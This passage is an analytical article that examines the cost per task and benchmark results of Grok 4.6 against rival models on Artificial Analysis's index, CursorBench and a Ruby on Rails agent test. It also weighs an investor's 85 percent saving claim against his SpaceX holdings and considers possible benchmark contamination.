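Artificial Analysis calculates the cost of cached input from the model's typical cache hit rate rather than the rate measured during the test. This keeps a temporary caching problem at one provider from distorting the result, but a published cost can change when the typical rate does, even without a new test or a new price.

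Artificial Analysis runs some benchmarks several times and averages the scores, but it leaves the repeats out of the cost. The $0.84 includes the cost of failed attempts. Grok 4.6 failed about half of its attempts on 𝜏³-Banking, a customer service benchmark.

### Two descriptions of the average

Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced cost per task in June and described it as the total cost of running the Intelligence Index divided by the number of tasks. By August, the firm was describing it as a weighted average of the average cost per task on each benchmark, using the benchmarks' weights in the index.

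The plain and weighted averages can give very different results. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, has 2,158 questions in the firm's version, while Terminal-Bench, which tests agents at a computer's command line, has 89 tasks. The exam therefore counts 24 times as much as Terminal-Bench in a plain average over tasks. In the weighted average, the exam has a weight of 12 percent and Terminal-Bench has 16 percent. If an exam question cost 5 cents and a terminal task cost $3, the plain average for these two benchmarks alone would be 17 cents and the weighted average would be $1.74.

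Later published figures fit a weighted average. For a later edition of the index, Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* gives a cost of $2,352 to run the whole index on Grok 4.6 at high effort, and $1.86 per task. Dividing the total by the cost per task gives about 1,260 tasks. The same division for GPT-5.6 Sol at max effort ($3,465 and $1.99) gives about 1,740. Both models ran the same tasks, so the two counts would match if the cost per task were a plain average.

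The June figures may have been plain averages, or the firm may have described its method loosely. The firm also changed its method on 30 July. It said this raised cost estimates slightly but had little effect on how models compared. Costs from before that date are therefore not strictly comparable with Grok 4.6's $0.84.

### The index in August

Grok 4.6's score and cost come from version 4.1.1 of the index, which Artificial Analysis launched on 6 August. Artificial Analysis (2026) called it a minor update, with new models to grade some answers and a corrected edition of 𝜏³-Banking. The firm mentioned no change in weights, so the weights below are those it published for version 4.1 in June.

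| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | Agents doing office work from many occupations | 20% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Agents doing software and system tasks at a command line | 16% |
| 𝜏³-Banking | Agents handling customer service for a simulated bank | 14% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Difficult academic questions | 12% |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual knowledge (8%) and not giving false answers (4%) | 12% |
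| SciCode | Scientific programming | 8% |
| GPQA Diamond | Multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry | 6% |
| AA-LCR | Questions about roughly 100,000 tokens of documents | 6% |
| CritPt | Research-level physics problems | 6% |

GDPval-AA, Terminal-Bench and 𝜏³-Banking make up half the index and supplied about 34 of Grok 4.6's 61 points. The model scored 88.4 percent on Terminal-Bench and 50.7 percent on 𝜏³-Banking. On GDPval-AA, which scores models through head-to-head comparisons, its Elo rating was 1753. The index converts that to about 63 percent.

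The agent benchmarks probably account for most of the cost too. If the other six benchmarks had cost nothing, the agent tasks would have averaged $1.68 each. Those six did add some cost, but a short question costs only a few cents on Grok 4.6, even with long reasoning, so the $0.84 is an average of many cheap questions and some much more expensive jobs. A company that uses Grok only for agent work like this should expect to pay more than $0.84 per task, and one that uses it only for short questions should expect to pay much less.

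On release day, Artificial Analysis didn't state which reasoning effort it used for Grok 4.6. Its *Grok 4.6 vs Claude Sonnet 5* later listed scores of 61 at high effort, 60 at extra high, 59 at medium and 52 at low. So the $0.84 figure is very probably for high effort, SpaceXAI's default. Artificial Analysis' later figure of $4.68 is for extra high effort on version 5 of the index.

Differences of a point or two on the index are not very informative. The model scored a point lower at extra high effort than at high effort, although it presumably reasoned more. The published scores of Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also rose by two points each between late July and 12 August, which is as large as the gap between Grok 4.6 and Opus 5.

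### Savings per task and savings per token

The table compares Grok 4.6's saving per task with its saving in token price. The token prices are Artificial Analysis's blended prices at release-day rates. The costs of Opus 5 and Fable 5 come from Artificial Analysis's *Opus 5* (2026), and Sol's cost comes from its *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026).

| Model and effort | Score in August | Cost per task | Date of cost | Grok's saving per task | Grok's saving in token price |
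|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6, high | 61 | $0.84 | 12 August | – | – |
| Kimi K3, effort not stated | slightly below Grok | $0.84 | 12 August | 0% | 42% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 61 | $1.04 | 9 July | 19% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5, max | 63 | $2.03 | 24 July | 59% | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5, max | 62 | $2.75 | 24 July | 69% | 82% |

Compared with Opus 5, Grok 4.6 saves nearly as much per task as it does per token. Compared with Sol, it loses most of that saving, and compared with Kimi K3 it saves nothing. Grok must have used more tokens than those two models, or a more expensive mix of them. Its blended price was 31 percent of Sol's, but its cost per task was 81 percent. That means Grok used about 2.6 times as many tokens as Sol if the tokens were in the blended mix, or about 1.6 times as many if 90 percent of them were cached.

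On release day, Artificial Analysis wrote that Grok 4.6 had about the same score as Sol "at a fraction of the output token price". That is true, but output tokens made up only about 43 percent of Sol's cost per task. In July, Sol generated about 15,000 output tokens per task, which at $30 per million cost $0.45 of the $1.04 total.

### How much the dates matter

The costs for Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5 predate the method change of 30 July, so they may be a little low compared with Grok's. *Finding the Performance–Cost–Speed Sweet Spot With LLMs*, a blog post by a user of several of these models, gives a later figure for checking Sol's cost. It lists Sol at max effort with a score of 61 and a cost of $0.95.

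That figure probably reflects OpenAI's price cut of 21 August. The post gives $0.18 per task for Sol at low effort, and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* gives the same amount next to a blended price that matches Sol's reduced rates. If the figure does reflect the cut, Grok 4.6 was about 12 percent cheaper per task than Sol at the reduced rates.

OpenAI's price cut lowered Sol's input rates by 20 percent and its output rate by a third, so the tokens that cost $0.95 after the cut would have cost between $1.19 and $1.43 before it. By this estimate, Grok was 29 to 41 percent cheaper than Sol on the day Grok came out, which is more than the 19 percent in the table but far less than the 69 percent difference in token price.

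Artificial Analysis's figure for Fable 5 also changed. It was $3.25 in June, which fits the firm's statement in July that Sol cost about a third as much. Two weeks after that statement, the firm gave Fable 5's cost as $2.75, and Sol's $1.04 is 38 percent of that. A new method is unlikely to be the reason, because the cost of Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, barely changed over the same period ($1.78 in June and $1.80 in July). Opus 4.8 served as a fallback for Fable 5 in both tests. If it handled more of the requests the second time, that would have lowered Fable 5's cost, but the firm gave no explanation. If Fable 5's cost is taken as $3.25, Grok would be 74 percent cheaper.

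Kimi K3 also became cheaper per task. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured it at $0.94 in July, when its token prices were the same as in August. A better cache hit rate could explain the fall to $0.84. A 10-cent difference between two models on this measure can therefore appear or disappear within a month.

### The rise from Grok 4.5

Grok 4.5 cost $0.31 per task when it came out in July, according to Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026). The August chart that Willison describes shows about $0.36, and the method change may explain the difference. At $0.84, Grok 4.6 cost 2.3 to 2.7 times as much per task as the model it replaced, though the headline token price was the same.

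Grok 4.6 scored five points higher than Grok 4.5. The published scores, 54 in July and 61 in August, differ by seven, but they come from different versions of the index. The cost per task rose by about ten cents for each extra point. Artificial Analysis called it unusual for a leading developer to hold its headline price flat while its model improved, but a customer who moved the same work from Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6 could still have seen the bill double.

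The higher price of cached input can't explain most of the increase. Even if all of the $0.36 had been for cached input at the old $0.30 rate, the new rate would have raised it only to $0.60. The rest must come from using more tokens or a more expensive mix of them. Artificial Analysis credited Grok 4.6 with "reasonable token efficiency", which makes sense in comparison with some of the rival models but not with Grok 4.5.

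Lowering Grok 4.6's effort setting doesn't match Grok 4.5's combination of score and cost. At low effort, Grok 4.6 cost $0.25 per task, but its score of 52 was about four points below Grok 4.5's. Medium effort scored only two points below high effort, but on a later version of the index it cost only about a fifth less.

### Turns and tokens on AA-Briefcase

Grok 4.6 looks more economical on AA-Briefcase, which Artificial Analysis ran separately from the index in August. In this benchmark, agents produce work such as reports, spreadsheets and presentations for business projects with thousands of source files. The firm grades the results against a list of requirements, compares them with other models' work, and combines the grades and comparisons into an Elo rating. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64 percent of their comparisons.

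Artificial Analysis reported that Grok 4.6 averaged 53 turns per task and used 0.5 billion input tokens, while Opus 5 at max effort averaged 103 turns per task and used 2.0 billion. These token counts can't be per task. Half a billion input tokens would cost at least $250 on Grok, even if all of them were cached. Grok would also have to process more than 9 million tokens per turn, but it accepts at most 500,000.

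The token counts make sense as totals for the whole benchmark, which has 91 tasks that each model attempts once. That would mean Grok read about 5.5 million tokens per task, or 104,000 per turn, and Opus 5 read about 22 million, or 213,000 per turn. The cost of Opus 5 supports this interpretation. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports $17.79 per task, and 22 million tokens cost $11 at the cached rate, which leaves about $7 for output and uncached input.

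When Artificial Analysis published the token counts, it gave no cost per task for Grok 4.6 on this benchmark, but the counts allow a rough estimate. If 90 percent of the 5.5 million tokens were cached, the input cost about $3.60. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 used 120,000 output tokens per task. The same number would cost $0.72 on Grok, bringing the total to about $4.30. If every request had been long enough for SpaceXAI's doubled rates, the total would be about $8.60.

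| Model and effort | Elo rating | Turns per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, max | 1720 | 103 | $17.79 |
| Claude Opus 5, extra high | 1693 | 91 | $14.26 |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 1606 | 76 | $10.41 |
| Grok 4.6 | 1577 | 53 | $4.30 to $8.60 (estimate) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1574 | 67 | $22.30 |
| Kimi K3 | 1543 | 83 | $10.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 1501 | 50 | – |

The ratings other than Grok's are from July, and they shift by a few points as the firm adds models. Still, Grok 4.6 was probably at least 60 percent cheaper than Fable 5 here for work of about the same quality. It was probably also cheaper than Kimi K3, although the two cost the same on the index. A buyer with long office projects has more reason to expect a saving from Grok than someone would think from the $0.84 figure alone.

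Grok's advantage in turns over Opus 5 is smaller when the two are closer in quality. Artificial Analysis wrote that Grok reached "a comparable answer in half the turns", but Opus 5 at max effort was rated 143 points higher and should win about 70 percent of comparisons. Opus 5 at high effort is a closer match. It took 76 turns and cost $10.41, so Grok used about 30 percent fewer turns. Sol took fewer turns than Grok, at 50, but had a lower rating.

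### Whether Grok 4.6 led on cost efficiency

Grok 4.6 was on the index's Pareto frontier on release day. Opus 5 and Fable 5 scored slightly higher but cost more than twice as much, and Sol had the same score but cost more. Grok 4.6 was the cheapest of the highest-scoring models, and in that sense it led on cost efficiency. The firm also found it on the frontier for each of the agent benchmarks in the index.

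Kimi K3 cost the same per task as Grok 4.6 but scored slightly lower. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, cost $0.04 per task in June, about a twentieth as much as Grok. It scored 44 then, much lower than Grok, though a new edition reached 53 in August. A model that cheap can be the better buy for work it does reliably, such as sorting routine emails.

Score divided by cost is a poor guide to which model to buy. Grok 4.6 ranks well down the list on that ratio, with about 73 points per dollar compared with about 156 for Grok 4.5 and 1,100 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. But a nearly useless model that scored 2 points at a tenth of a cent per task would beat all three, with 2,000 points per dollar.

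Grok's place on the frontier also depended on the effort setting. At low effort it scored 52 at $0.25 per task. OpenAI's small GPT-5.6 Luna, at max effort, had the same score in August. Luna cost $0.21 per task in July, and OpenAI's 80 percent price cut at the end of that month would have lowered the cost of the same token use to about $0.04. A customer using Grok at low effort to save money could have had the same score from Luna for about a sixth of the price.

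## Coding tasks and the claim of 85 percent lower cost

By Artificial Analysis's figures, Grok 4.6 is 69 to 74 percent cheaper per task than Claude Fable 5. In a post on 12 August, Gavin Baker claimed an 85 percent discount for "roughly the same performance" as Fable 5 at max effort. He was comparing list prices, which he put at 80 percent lower for input and 88 percent lower for output, but he didn't explain how he combined those figures into 85 percent.

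### Which comparisons give 85 percent

| Comparison | Grok 4.6 | Claude Fable 5 | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output price per million tokens | $6.00 | $50.00 | 88% |
| Average price, three fresh input tokens to one output token | $3.00 | $20.00 | 85% |
| CursorBench 3.2, cost per task | $2.81 | $17.32 | 84% |
| Artificial Analysis's blended price | $1.35 | $7.70 | 82% |
| Fresh input price per million tokens | $2.00 | $10.00 | 80% |
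| Intelligence Index, cost per task, June figure for Fable 5 | $0.84 | $3.25 | 74% |
| Intelligence Index, cost per task, July figure for Fable 5 | $0.84 | $2.75 | 69% |

A mix of three input tokens to one output token gives exactly 85 percent. People often use that mix to average a model's input and output prices, so Baker may have used it. He may also have picked a round number between 80 and 88. Both are guesses, but a comparison of list prices fits his post better than any measured cost does.

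The three-to-one mix leaves out cached input and includes far more output than an agent normally produces. On the mostly cached mix in the price comparison above, the saving was 73 percent.

Of the measured savings, the one on CursorBench is closest to 85 percent, but it probably wasn't Baker's source. The Grok figure of $2.81 circulated on 21 August, nine days after his post, and it is for extra high effort, which SpaceXAI's launch table doesn't include. Still, the saving on this set of realistic coding tasks was close to the one he claimed.

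Other sources gave different figures that week. The summary of the AI Daily Brief podcast episode *Grok 4.6 Shows How Fast Your AI Options Are Expanding* (2026) put the saving over Fable 5 at 73 percent. *The New Gorky Boy* (2026), from the programming newsletter Bytes, put Grok's cost at a tenth of Fable 5's, citing what it called "trust me bro" benchmarks. That would be a saving of 90 percent, larger than any in the table.

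### Baker's stake in SpaceX

Baker's firm, Atreides Management, held 27,332,943 SpaceX shares on 30 June, worth $4.67 billion. That number comes from the firm's 13F, the quarterly holdings report that large investment managers file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, as reproduced on Equibles' *Atreides Management, LP*. SpaceX was the firm's largest position, at roughly 42 percent of the portfolio according to Benzinga's *SpaceX Stock Is Everywhere* (2026) and 33 percent according to Equibles. Equibles' figure is apparently lower because it also counts options.

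A 13F shows only what a firm held at the end of a quarter. HoldingsIntel's *Atreides Management, LP* lists about 27.4 million SpaceX shares in the third-quarter filing, slightly more than in June. Atreides therefore almost certainly held a large stake when Baker posted, although it could have bought and sold shares between the quarter-ends. A $1 rise in SpaceX's share price would add about $27 million to the value of a stake that size.

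The shares belong to funds that Atreides manages, and the filing doesn't show whether Baker owns any himself. He runs the firm, and WhaleWisdom describes him as its portfolio manager and the managing member of the company that controls it. He had also publicly made the case for SpaceX before. *Gavin Baker* (2026), a summary of an interview he gave in June, lists Cursor's adoption by half of the Fortune 500 as one of the near-term drivers he saw for the company.

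None of this changes the price arithmetic, which anyone can repeat. But it is a reason to look harder at the parts of the claim that involve judgment, which are "roughly the same performance" and the choice of Fable 5 at max effort as the comparison. In Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026), John Belton, a portfolio manager at Gabelli Funds, said of SpaceX and Meta, "I wouldn't say they've caught up to OpenAI or Anthropic."

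Fable 5 also made up only 6 percent of the Anthropic tokens that businesses bought, according to data from the company Ramp cited by The AI Daily Brief. The podcast attributes this partly to the price and partly to Anthropic's rule of keeping customers' data for 30 days. Businesses were therefore mostly using cheaper Anthropic models, and would have saved less than Baker's figure by moving to Grok.

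### How CursorBench works

Cursor built its own benchmark because public benchmark scores had stopped matching developers' opinions of the models, according to Anthropic's profile of Nate Schmidt, the Cursor engineer who maintains the benchmark. Most public tests state a problem clearly, while Cursor's tasks are closer to the vague requests that people type. In one task, the user blames the wrong module for a fault, to test whether the model questions that or goes along with it.

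Cursor has added new kinds of work to its benchmark. Version 3.0 covered editing, restructuring and fixing code. Version 3.1 added planning, code review and questions about how a codebase works, and version 3.2 added tasks on following instructions and using more advanced tools. Scores from different versions aren't comparable. Fable 5 scores 72.9 percent at max effort in Anthropic's profile and 70.5 percent on the version 3.2 leaderboard.

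Cursor calculates the cost of a task by multiplying the tokens the model used by its list prices for fresh input, cached input, cache writes and output. Cursor appears to base its figures on the caching that happened during the test, whereas Artificial Analysis uses a typical cache hit rate instead.

The leaderboard also appears to list output tokens and turns per task, which are 103,525 and 72 for Fable 5 at max effort. The token count can't include input, because 103,525 tokens would cost only $5.18 even at Fable 5's output price, and the average bill was $17.32. Output was therefore about 30 percent of the bill, and Baker's 88 percent applies only to that part.

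### Grok 4.6's results on CursorBench

SpaceXAI's launch table gave Grok 4.6 a score of 69.9 percent at high effort. On 21 August, Elon Musk shared another X user's post that listed a score of 70.8 percent at extra high effort and a cost of $2.81 per task. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 tops CursorBench at $2.81 per task, far below rivals* (2026) reproduces the post. The post's scores and costs for three rival models match Cursor's leaderboard exactly, which makes its Grok figures more credible.

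| Model and effort | Score | Cost per task | Saving with Grok 4.6 at extra high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6, extra high | 70.8% | $2.81 | – |
| Claude Fable 5, max | 70.5% | $17.32 | 84% |
| Claude Opus 5, max | 70.0% | $8.23 | 66% |
| Grok 4.6, high | 69.9% | not published | – |
| Claude Fable 5, extra high | 68.4% | $11.73 | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 67.2% | $5.69 | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 66.7% | $3.91 | 28% |
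| Claude Fable 5, high | 66.5% | $8.77 | 68% |
| Claude Fable 5, medium | 65.2% | $6.80 | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5, low | 62.1% | $4.46 | 37% |

SpaceXAI published no cost alongside the score for high effort. If that cost was $2.60 or less, Grok at its default setting would be at least 85 percent cheaper than Fable 5 at max. High effort usually costs less than extra high, but a lower effort setting isn't always cheaper. Grok 4.5 cost $1.54 at medium effort and $1.51 at high.

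Lower token prices probably explain only part of the 84 percent difference in cost. If both models had used the same number of tokens, with 90 percent of them cached, Grok would have cost about $4.70 per task. It cost 40 percent less than that, so it probably used fewer tokens too. Grok 4.5 also used few tokens. At high effort, it took 33 turns and generated about 19,500 output tokens per task, less than a fifth of what Fable 5 generated at max effort.

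The $17.32 is the highest cost on Cursor's leaderboard. Grok's saving falls to 68 percent when Fable 5 runs at high effort, its default, and to 37 percent when it runs at low effort. But Fable 5's score falls too. At low effort, Fable 5 scores almost nine points below Grok and still costs more, so turning the effort down doesn't make it the better buy on this benchmark.

Claude Opus 5 is a more useful comparison for Grok than Fable 5 is. At max effort, Opus 5 scored half a point less than Fable 5 and cost less than half as much, so a customer choosing on these figures would already prefer it. Switching from Opus 5 to Grok would save that customer 66 percent.

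Grok's advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol shrank the day Musk shared the post, because OpenAI's price cut took effect then. If Sol used the same tokens at the new rates, its cost at max effort would fall from $5.69 to about $4.44, and Grok's saving would fall from 51 to 37 percent.

OpenAI's small GPT-5.6 Luna scored 61.1 percent at max effort, one point below Fable 5 at low effort. Cursor listed it at $1.97 per task, a price that appears to predate OpenAI's July price cut. The same tokens would cost about $0.39 after the cut, a seventh of Grok's $2.81. Grok is an expensive choice for work where a score in the low sixties is good enough.

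### Whether to trust CursorBench on Grok

SpaceX owns both SpaceXAI, which makes Grok 4.6, and Cursor, which makes CursorBench. Its purchase of Cursor was still pending when SpaceXAI published the model's first CursorBench score, but was complete by the time Musk shared the higher one. Anthropic's profile calls CursorBench an internal benchmark, so outsiders depend on Cursor for the scores and token counts.

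Cursor does have some reason to rank models fairly, because it also sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and would lose customers if its rankings steered them to a worse one. Anthropic called the company "an unusually neutral judge" for that reason, though in an article promoting Fable 5's high score.

Cursor also disclosed on the leaderboard that its future owner, SpaceXAI, had unintentionally trained Grok 4.5 on an earlier copy of Cursor's code, which gave the model an advantage on the benchmark. Cursor wrote that "the exact score impact is unclear" and that the data had been removed for future models. SpaceXAI repeats Grok 4.5's score of 66.7 percent in its launch table for Grok 4.6 without mentioning the problem.

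Grok 4.6 is one of those future models, so its own training data shouldn't have included Cursor's code. Some of the advantage could still have carried over. SpaceXAI says Grok 4.6 builds on Grok 4.5, and that the company used the older model to generate training examples for the new one. The company filtered out problematic examples, but it doesn't say in its announcement whether it looked for traces of Cursor's code, or whether Grok 4.6 started from a version of the model that had already been trained on that code.

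SpaceXAI's table allows an indirect test of whether Grok 4.6 still has an unfair advantage on CursorBench. If it does, it should do better against Fable 5 there than on other coding benchmarks. The table compares Grok at high effort with its rivals at max effort.

| Coding benchmark | Grok 4.6 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok's gap to Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 3.2 | 69.9% | 70.5% | 67.2% | −0.6 |
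| FrontierCode 1.1 (Extended) | 61.3% | 63.6% | 60.6% | −2.3 |
| APEX-SWE | 56.4% | 58.8% | – | −2.4 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 65.9% | 70% | 73% | −4.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 26% | 34.1% | 34.6% | −8.1 |

The gap is smallest on CursorBench, which is what we would expect if some advantage remained. But there are innocent explanations too. SpaceXAI may have trained the model on similar work, or CursorBench may separate good models less well than Terminal-Bench does. Grok 4.6 also gained only 3.2 points over Grok 4.5 on CursorBench, compared with 11.9 on DeepSWE and 10.3 on Terminal-Bench. The smaller gain would make sense if Grok 4.5's score was inflated and Grok 4.6's is less so.

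The claim that Grok 4.6 was number one on CursorBench is based on a lead of 0.3 points. Cursor warns that small differences may not be statistically meaningful. Even on a benchmark of 1,000 tasks, each graded pass or fail, chance would typically move a score near 70 percent by about 1.4 points. Grok 4.6, Fable 5 and Opus 5 were effectively tied. The sixfold difference in cost between Grok and Fable 5 is much too large to dismiss as chance.

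### The Ruby on Rails tests

The open-source project behind Ruby on Rails, a framework for building web applications, ran a test that doesn't depend on Cursor. In *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) gave each model three attempts at each of 21 programming tasks on one application, and judged the results with tests the models couldn't see. They published the raw record of the runs, including every command and the cost, so outsiders can check the results.

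Grok 4.6 passed 52 of its 63 runs, or 83 percent, and the whole set cost $49. The table compares it with four models whose costs Kryukov and Petrov gave in a second report on 2 September. The last column shows the total cost divided by the number of runs that passed.

| Model | Runs passed | Total cost | Cost per passed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58 (92%) | $75 | $1.29 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 58 (92%) | $120 | $2.07 |
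| Claude Fable 5 | 57 (90%) | $146 | $2.56 |
| Grok 4.6 | 52 (83%) | $49 | $0.94 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 52 (83%) | $3.31 | $0.06 |

With all models at their default effort, Grok cost 66 percent less than Fable 5 for the same number of attempts and 63 percent less per passed run. On CursorBench, Grok at extra high effort cost 68 percent less than Fable 5 at high effort, which is Fable 5's default.

Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September, narrowed the cost difference to 35 percent for the same number of attempts. GLM 5.3 Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, passed as many runs as Grok at a fifteenth of the cost.

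The difference in quality is less certain. Kryukov and Petrov estimate that each score could be off by about five points either way, so a seven-point gap between Grok and Fable 5 could be partly or wholly due to chance. In 33 percent of their runs, Grok used the right built-in Rails feature without being shown it, about as often as Fable 5 did.

Fable 5 failed all three runs of one task, which accounted for half of its six failures. The task's instructions read like the report of a penetration test, in which security experts try to break into a system with its owner's permission. Without that task, Fable 5 passed 57 of 60 runs, or 95 percent, and Grok passed at most 87 percent. A customer who does no security work may therefore see a larger gap in quality than the one between the headline scores.

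Running the whole set on Fable 5 cost $97 more than on Grok and produced five more passes, or $19.40 per extra pass. If a programmer costs $60 an hour, that is about 19 minutes of work. Fable 5 would be cheaper overall if a programmer needed longer than that to notice and repair each failure.

### "Roughly the same performance"

Fable 5 beat Grok 4.6 on all five coding benchmarks in SpaceXAI's table. The three benchmarks Grok won cover office and legal work. The gaps on CursorBench, FrontierCode and APEX-SWE are under three points, so "roughly the same performance" is a fair description of those results. It exaggerates the similarity on DeepSWE and is wrong for Terminal-Bench 3.0, where Fable 5 completed almost a third more tasks.

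SpaceXAI's method could exaggerate the gaps slightly. The company used the best published score for each rival model but ran Grok below its highest effort setting. At extra high effort, Grok gained about a point on CursorBench. A gain of that size on Terminal-Bench would still leave Grok seven points behind.

Baker also called Grok "Pareto dominant", which requires it to score at least as high as Fable 5. Grok probably meets that standard on AA-Briefcase. It doesn't on the Intelligence Index, or on any of the five coding benchmarks at the effort level SpaceXAI reported. Its CursorBench result at extra high effort would qualify, by 0.3 points.

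According to the AI Daily Brief's summary, Baker also claimed "absolute Pareto dominance" over GPT-5.6 Sol. The claim fits the Intelligence Index, where the two models tied and Grok cost less, but Sol scored seven to nine points higher on DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 3.0.

A lower success rate reduces the saving. SpaceXAI gives no costs for Terminal-Bench 3.0, but if Grok were 68 percent cheaper per attempt there, as it was on CursorBench against Fable 5 at high effort, its cost per completed task would be 58 percent lower than Fable 5's. That is still a large saving for a customer who has many similar tasks and can leave some of them undone. Grok's lower price doesn't help a customer who needs one particular task finished if only Fable 5 can do it.

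## Whether the advantage holds on harder tasks and against newer models

Grok 4.6's savings of 84 percent on CursorBench and 69 percent on the Intelligence Index are from August. Since then, Cursor and Artificial Analysis have moved to harder tasks, and the main rivals have released new models. Either change alone could shrink Grok's advantage.

### The same models on harder coding tasks

By October, Cursor had replaced version 3.2 of its benchmark with version 4.0. The new problems are longer, and Cursor says they involve editing, restructuring and investigating code, working out what the user intended, managing jobs and keeping to a design. Scores from the two versions aren't comparable, but the gaps between models are informative.

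| Model and effort | Score on 3.2 | Score on 4.0 | Cost on 3.2 | Cost on 4.0 | Rise in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6, extra high | 70.8% | 41.4% | $2.81 | $6.10 | 2.2 times |
| Claude Opus 5, max | 70.0% | 46.6% | $8.23 | $11.95 | 1.45 times |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 66.7% | 44.7% | $3.91 | $9.00 | 2.3 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 67.2% | 41.7% | $5.69 | $8.23 | 1.45 times |

Grok's saving over Opus 5 at max effort fell from 66 to 49 percent, and its score went from about the same to five points lower. The cost of Opus 5 at high effort rose as steeply as Grok's. But a customer no longer needs Opus 5 at high or max effort to match Grok's score. At low effort, Opus 5 scored 40.7 percent for $4.87, within a point of Grok and 20 percent cheaper. OpenAI's mid-priced GPT-5.6 Terra, also on sale in August, scored 41.3 percent at max effort for $5.14.

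Against Sol at max effort, which had nearly the same score, the saving fell from 51 to 26 percent. This comparison is less certain because Sol's $8.23 may not include OpenAI's August price cut, which Cursor's list of changes doesn't mention. If it is based on the old prices, the same tokens would cost about $6.40 now, and Grok's saving would be about 5 percent. If it already includes the cut, the earlier saving would be 37 percent when recalculated at the reduced prices, so the fall was from 37 to 26 percent.

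### Where Grok's extra cost came from

Grok 4.6 generated about 50,000 output tokens per task on version 4.0, which accounted for about $0.30 of the $6.10 cost. The other $5.80 was for input, or about 10 cents a turn over 56 turns. The comparable figures are about nine cents for Opus 5 at max effort and seven for Sol, even though fresh input costs at least twice as much with either model as with Grok. Cursor doesn't publish input token counts, so the explanations below are hypotheses.

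The agent may have been rereading a very long context, and Grok has no price advantage over Opus 5 or Sol on cached input. The costs at different effort levels fit this explanation. From low to high effort, Grok's turns rose from 32 to 48, a factor of 1.5, and its input cost rose from about $2.15 to $4.95, a factor of 2.3. Rereading costs grow roughly with the square of the number of turns, so 1.5 times as many turns would cost about 2.25 times as much.

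SpaceXAI's surcharge on long prompts may have added to the bill. If all of Grok's input had been billed at the ordinary cached rate, $5.80 would have covered 11.6 million tokens, an average of 207,000 per turn, which is already above the 200,000 at which the rates double. If the context instead grew evenly from 20,000 to 250,000 tokens over the 56 turns, with perfect caching, the run would cost about $4.45 at ordinary rates and $5.96 with the surcharge, close to the measured figure. Sol's surcharge starts at longer prompts, which could explain why its cost rose less. But Cursor doesn't say in its description of its method whether it applies these surcharges.

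Much shorter prompts could also produce the same bill if caching was poor. If Grok's requests averaged 100,000 tokens and about 64 percent of the input was cached, the input would cost $5.80. In that case, a customer with better caching would pay less than the benchmark figure.

### Why the Intelligence Index now lists $4.68

Artificial Analysis's page for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6 now lists a score of 31 and a cost of $4.68 per task, compared with 61 and $0.84 in August. The list price hasn't changed, but the index has moved to version 5, and the page now shows results at extra high effort. Artificial Analysis (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the score of 61 was for high effort.

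Only two of the nine benchmarks that made up the index in August remain, AA-Omniscience and CritPt, both in new versions. The table breaks down Grok's current score, using the weights Artificial Analysis published for version 5.0.1.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight | Grok 4.6's result | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase 1.1 | Long office projects | 15% | Elo of 1538 | 7.8 |
| AA-Omniscience 1.1 | Factual knowledge (10%) and not giving false answers (5%) | 15% | 46.2% and 60.3% | 7.6 |
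| CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics | 10% | 40.0% | 4.0 |
| AutomationBench-AA | Automating work across business apps | 5% | 67.0% | 3.4 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% | 19.8% | 3.0 |
| HLE-Diamond | Difficult academic questions | 10% | 21.5% | 2.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | Software and system tasks at a command line | 10% | 17.2% | 1.7 |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% | 17.2% | 0.9 |
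| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research at a command line | 15% | 2.9% | 0.4 |

FrontierCode and the two Terminal-Bench tests make up 40 percent of the index, and Grok earns only about five points from them. The model hasn't become worse. It scores 88.0 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the version used in the August index, compared with 88.4 percent in August.

The cost rose 5.6-fold, and other published figures give a rough idea of why. At high effort, Grok cost $1.86 per task on an intermediate edition of the index, 2.2 times the August figure. That edition probably dates from September, because its $1.99 cost for Sol matches the figure in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026), published on 29 September.

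The cost of OpenAI's larger GPT-6 Astra shows how much the later changes to the index added. At max effort it was $3.26 per task in September, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* now gives $6.24, 1.9 times as much, with the same list price. If Grok's cost at high effort rose by the same factor, it would now be about $3.56. The move from high to extra high effort could account for the rest of the increase.

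On the harder tasks in the September edition, Grok's $1.86 is 7 percent below Sol's $1.99, whereas on the August tasks the saving was about 12 percent at Sol's reduced price. The two models had the same score in August, but on GDP.pdf, a test added to the index in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Sol 28.2 percent and Grok 17.2 percent. The firm later changed how it handles the page images, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

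### Newer models on the same coding tasks

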